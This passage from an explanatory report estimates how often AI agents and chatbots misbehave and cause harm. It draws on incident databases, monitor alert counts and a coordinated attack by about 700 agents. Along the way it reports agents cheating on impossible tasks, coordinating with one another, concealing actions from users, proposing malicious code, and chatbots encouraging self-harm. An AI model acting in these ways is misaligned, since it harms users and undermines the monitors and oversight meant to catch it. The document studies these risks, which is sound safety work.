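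The rate depends heavily on the denominator. The 700 agents were 58% of those on the board but only 1% to 4% of all the agents launched, if "tens of thousands" means between 20,000 and 90,000. Of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack, more than 90% quickly joined in.

In this case, p depended on how many other agents were running. A tester who ran the agents one at a time, with no way for them to communicate, could have sampled thousands without seeing a coordinated attack. A p measured on isolated agents is therefore too low for agents that can influence each other.

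A simple model shows by how much. Suppose each agent that misbehaves leads R others to do the same, on average. If R is below 1, each original event grows into a cluster with an average size of

**1 + R + R² + … = 1 ÷ (1 − R)**

With R at 0.5 the average cluster has two events, and with R at 0.9 it has ten. If isolated agents misbehave in one episode in 10,000 and R is 0.9, the actual rate is one in 1,000. When R is 1 or more, a cluster can keep growing until it runs out of agents. The Hugging Face attack was more complicated, because the agents used a common board and some assigned work to others.

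Impossible tasks were another shared cause of the agents' behaviour, unrelated to communication. An estimated 30% to 40% of the test's tasks could not be solved in the intended way, and the agents that looked for a way to cheat had usually received one of these. Wijk and colleagues also found that about 95% of the agents involved in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. The rates are therefore weak evidence about ordinary use of OpenAI's products, but the incident shows that the actions of 700 agents can amount to a single event.

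### What incident databases count

Many records of AI incidents depend on the press. The AI Incident Database collects reports that people submit, mostly news articles, and groups them into numbered incidents. By September 2026 it had reached number 1697, which concerns a police officer who used a licence-plate reader to track a woman he was dating. The total therefore includes human misuse of AI as well as misbehaviour by models.

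A single database entry can cover many events. The AI Incident Database's *Supply chains* page lists all 19 actions from the AISI tests as one incident. In a monitor run by the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, the entry *AI Chatbots Increasingly Disobey Instructions and Cause Real-World Harm* (2026) covers a study of nearly 700 separate cases. Conversely, *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), which analyses 1,331 incidents involving children, cautions that databases may record related events separately and that a single product can generate many incidents.

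That study of nearly 700 cases is *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026). The researchers, at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in London, searched the social network X for screenshots and shared transcripts of AI systems acting against their users' wishes or concealing what they did. They collected 3.4 million posts from October 2025 to March 2026. A language model narrowed these to 183,420 possible reports, and a more capable one found clear evidence in 895. After merging reports of the same incident, the researchers had 698 incidents.

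METR's catalogue, *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, lists 44 cases in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. Of these, 18 come from METR's own evaluations, 24 from public documents and 2 from companies that reported them anonymously. METR found more than 100 cheating solutions in its evaluations but included only the most interesting.

| Record | Size | What one entry covers |
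|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Number 1697 by September 2026 | One event or a group of related ones |
| *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* | 1,331 | A reported incident involving a child |
| Shaffer Shane and colleagues | 698 in five months | One case that someone posted on X, after merging duplicates |
| METR | 44 | One agent incident, selected for interest or detail |

None of these totals can be converted to a rate, because none comes with the number of responses, actions or episodes that produced it. Companies do have such denominators for their internal agents. In March 2026, OpenAI reported that its monitors had covered tens of millions of internal coding episodes and raised about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity, many from deliberate tests, and none at the highest severity. Anthropic has also counted agent decisions and blocks on its internal platform. But both companies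 counted what a monitor flagged, and only among agents used by their own staff.

### How many events go unreported

The gap can be large for private conversations. GPT-5.4 Thinking gave unsafe replies about self-harm at a rate of 3.7 per 100,000 responses. If a tenth of the reference day's responses came from such a model, as assumed earlier for fabrications, it would give 9,250 unsafe replies a day, or 3.4 million a year.

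In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) searched the AI Incident Database for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged a US user's suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or failed to discourage them. They found two matching entries for 2024 and twelve for 2025, though only six of the twelve describe individual cases.

The two figures cover different countries and years and are based on different definitions, but these differences are unlikely to explain the gap. Suppose US users received a tenth of the 3.4 million replies, and only one in 100 of those was serious enough to belong in the database. That would still leave 3,400 replies a year, more than 500 times the number of individual cases. Most such conversations probably stay private unless the user, a relative or a court makes them public.

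Agent incidents are similarly recorded only if someone notices the behaviour, recognises that it matters and posts about it publicly. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience has since turned its search of X into an observatory, which has recorded more than 1,600 "loss-of-control incidents" in 2026, according to Eastern Eye. Most of the posts come from software developers, who can check what an agent did to their files, while a person who uses an agent to book travel may never check.

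An invented example shows how these hurdles combine. Suppose users notice one event in 10, recognise half of those as important and post about one in 100 of those they recognise, and that the search finds half of the posts. One event in 4,000 would then enter the record. Shaffer Shane and colleagues found about ten incidents a day in their last month, which would imply 40,000 events a day. If the shares for noticing and posting could each be ten times higher or lower, the daily number could be anywhere from 400 to 4 million. That range covers four orders of magnitude, and Mengesha and colleagues advise against giving any estimate when the plausible range exceeds two.

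News coverage also distorts the incident record. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) says that only a very small fraction of the incidents reported in the media reach the AI Incident Database, and nearly all of those come from English-language articles. Journalists also prefer surprising or controversial stories. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* adds that gradual harms, such as growing dependence on a chatbot, rarely produce a single reportable event.

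Legal reporting duties will close only part of the gap. As of May 2026, Mengesha and colleagues found AI-specific duties only in the European Union, California and, from 2027, New York. The EU's rules cover serious incidents involving high-risk systems and the most capable general-purpose models, but do not require the authorities to publish the reports. The California and New York laws apply to a handful of developers and cover catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control.

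Recorded counts can show that an estimate is too low, but hardly ever that it is too high. If users documented ten events in a week, a developer's figures that implied one event a year would be wrong, but figures that implied 40,000 a day could be right.

Even a minimum count depends on the quality of the records behind it. In the self-harm study, the researchers' software estimated how many instances of harm each entry contained, for a total of 10,014 to 110,025 in 2025. The six individual cases can't account for much of that, so nearly all of it must come from the other six entries, of which three describe safety tests and three are composite accounts. The increase from 2 to at least 10,014 in a year therefore reflects what the entries contain, not a 5,000-fold increase in harm.

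A small rate of false positives could greatly inflate the count from posts on X. In the final scoring, the model selected 895 of 183,420 reports, or about 0.5%. If it wrongly selected 0.25% of all the reports, about half of the 895 would be false positives. The researchers told the model to score conservatively, and on 52 test posts it agreed with the human consensus slightly better than the two human reviewers agreed with each other. But 52 posts are far too few to detect an error rate of 0.25%.

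### From events to harm

An unwanted action does no damage if something stops it in time. The expected number of harmful events is therefore

**events × chance that safeguards miss an event × chance that a missed event does damage**

In the earlier example, agents produced 3,000 events a day. Suppose an automatic monitor misses 10% of them, people reviewing the agents' work miss 20% of what gets past the monitor, and 5% of the remaining events do damage:

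3,000 × 0.10 × 0.20 × 0.05 = 3 harmful events a day,

or about 1,100 a year. The 20% has to be the reviewers' miss rate for events the monitor has already missed. If reviewers look for the same warning signs as the monitor, they may catch none of these, and there would be 15 harmful events a day instead of three.

Clustering also affects safeguards. A monitor that misses 10% of events might miss a tenth of the events from each cause, or all the events from a tenth of the causes. The average is the same, but in the second case a burst of 1,000 events could pass without an alert.

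In the AISI tests, the most serious attempts failed, and the investigation found no evidence of resulting harm. In one case, an agent proposed malicious code to a public software project, and a human maintainer rejected it. The 19 actions belonged to a few connected behaviours, so they were not independent chances for harm. With 19 independent chances, the 95% upper limit on the probability of harm per chance would be about 16% by the rule of three, but with only three it would be 63%. AISI says that the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases.

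METR's catalogue is somewhat encouraging. In none of the 44 incidents did an agent effectively disable a monitor or erase the evidence from its logs, and METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught them all. However, the catalogue includes only incidents that someone discovered. METR acknowledges that it cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies missed or did not report, so the chance that safeguards miss an event could be much higher than the catalogue suggests.

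The formula also needs adapting when the harm comes from what a model writes. People who received sycophantic replies in April 2025 read them immediately, so the main safeguard was how quickly OpenAI rolled back the update. Each additional day exposed users to perhaps a billion more replies, assuming GPT-4o wrote half of ChatGPT's replies. If OpenAI had taken 40 days to act instead of four, the expected harm would have been roughly ten times as great.

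Finally, harmful events vary in how much damage they do. If 999 of every 1,000 cost $100 and the other costs $10 million, the expensive one accounts for 99% of the expected loss. A company could prevent half of its harmful events and barely reduce the total damage if it prevented only the cheap ones.

### Absolute counts or rates per use?

A service that handles billions of requests will have many failures even if it is very safe, which is the main reason to judge it by its failure rate. Mengesha and colleagues point out that a raw count of incidents combines how often people report harm, how much they use AI and how often a use causes harm. Only the last indicates whether the technology is becoming more dangerous. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 incidents, links OpenAI to more incidents than any company registered with the US financial regulator except Alphabet, Google's parent.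 Both companies also run some of the most widely used AI products and get a lot of press coverage, so the ranking does not show that their products are unusually dangerous.

The case for rates is strongest when AI takes over work that people already do. Suppose clerks make 100 harmful errors per million forms and an AI system makes 20. Over a billion forms, the system will make 20,000 harmful errors, while the clerks would have made 100,000. Each of the system's errors could become a news story, and someone who looked only at those might ban the system and cause 80,000 more errors. Kalra and Paddock compared driverless cars with human drivers in this way.

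*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insurance for AI agents, combines several sources into an index of incidents and finds that it has grown more slowly than usage, which would mean fewer incidents per use. But the paper says that under-reporting in one of these sources, the AI Incident Database, is probably growing as AI becomes routine. Incidents per use could then appear to fall only because journalists have lost interest in reporting them.

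On X, by contrast, reported incidents increased. Shaffer Shane and colleagues found 65 in their first month and 319 in their last, a 4.9-fold increase, while possible reports increased only 1.7-fold. This suggests that growing public discussion of the subject doesn't fully explain the rise. It doesn't show that agents misbehave more often per task, because the number of posts is also a poor measure of how much work agents do. If developers gave agents five times as many tasks in that period, the rate per task would have stayed about the same.

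One argument for absolute counts is that people who are harmed are no better off because a billion other requests went well. A rate can obscure this. The framework of Mengesha and colleagues, for example, classifies a trend as "Mitigating" when use rises and harm per use falls. If use grew fivefold and the number of people harmed tripled, harm per use would fall by 40% and the trend would count as mitigating. Hospitals, courts and security teams would still have to deal with three times as many cases.

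Much AI use also adds to what people did before. Someone who asks a chatbot about a symptom might otherwise have phoned a nurse, searched the web or done nothing. If they would have done nothing, the chatbot's mistake replaces no human error, so any harm it causes is additional, as are the chatbot's benefits. A comparison with human error is fair only for uses that replace human work, and it requires a human error rate measured with the same definition and the same effort to find mistakes.

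A thousand copies of one model can be riskier than a thousand clerks with the same error rate, because the copies can all start making the same mistake at once after an update. Clerks have different habits and bad days, so their mistakes are spread out and colleagues can often correct them.

For a severe harm, the absolute count has to come first, because it determines which rate is acceptable, as with civil aviation's one-in-a-billion limit. If society would tolerate one event of some kind per year, and a service gives as many responses as a year of reference days, the acceptable probability is

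1 ÷ (365 × 2.5 billion) ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻¹² per response.

If traffic doubled, the rate would have to halve to keep the expected count at one event a year. A developer who only matched last year's rate would expect two. If those events came in clusters of 100, the developer would most likely see none for decades before seeing 100 at once.
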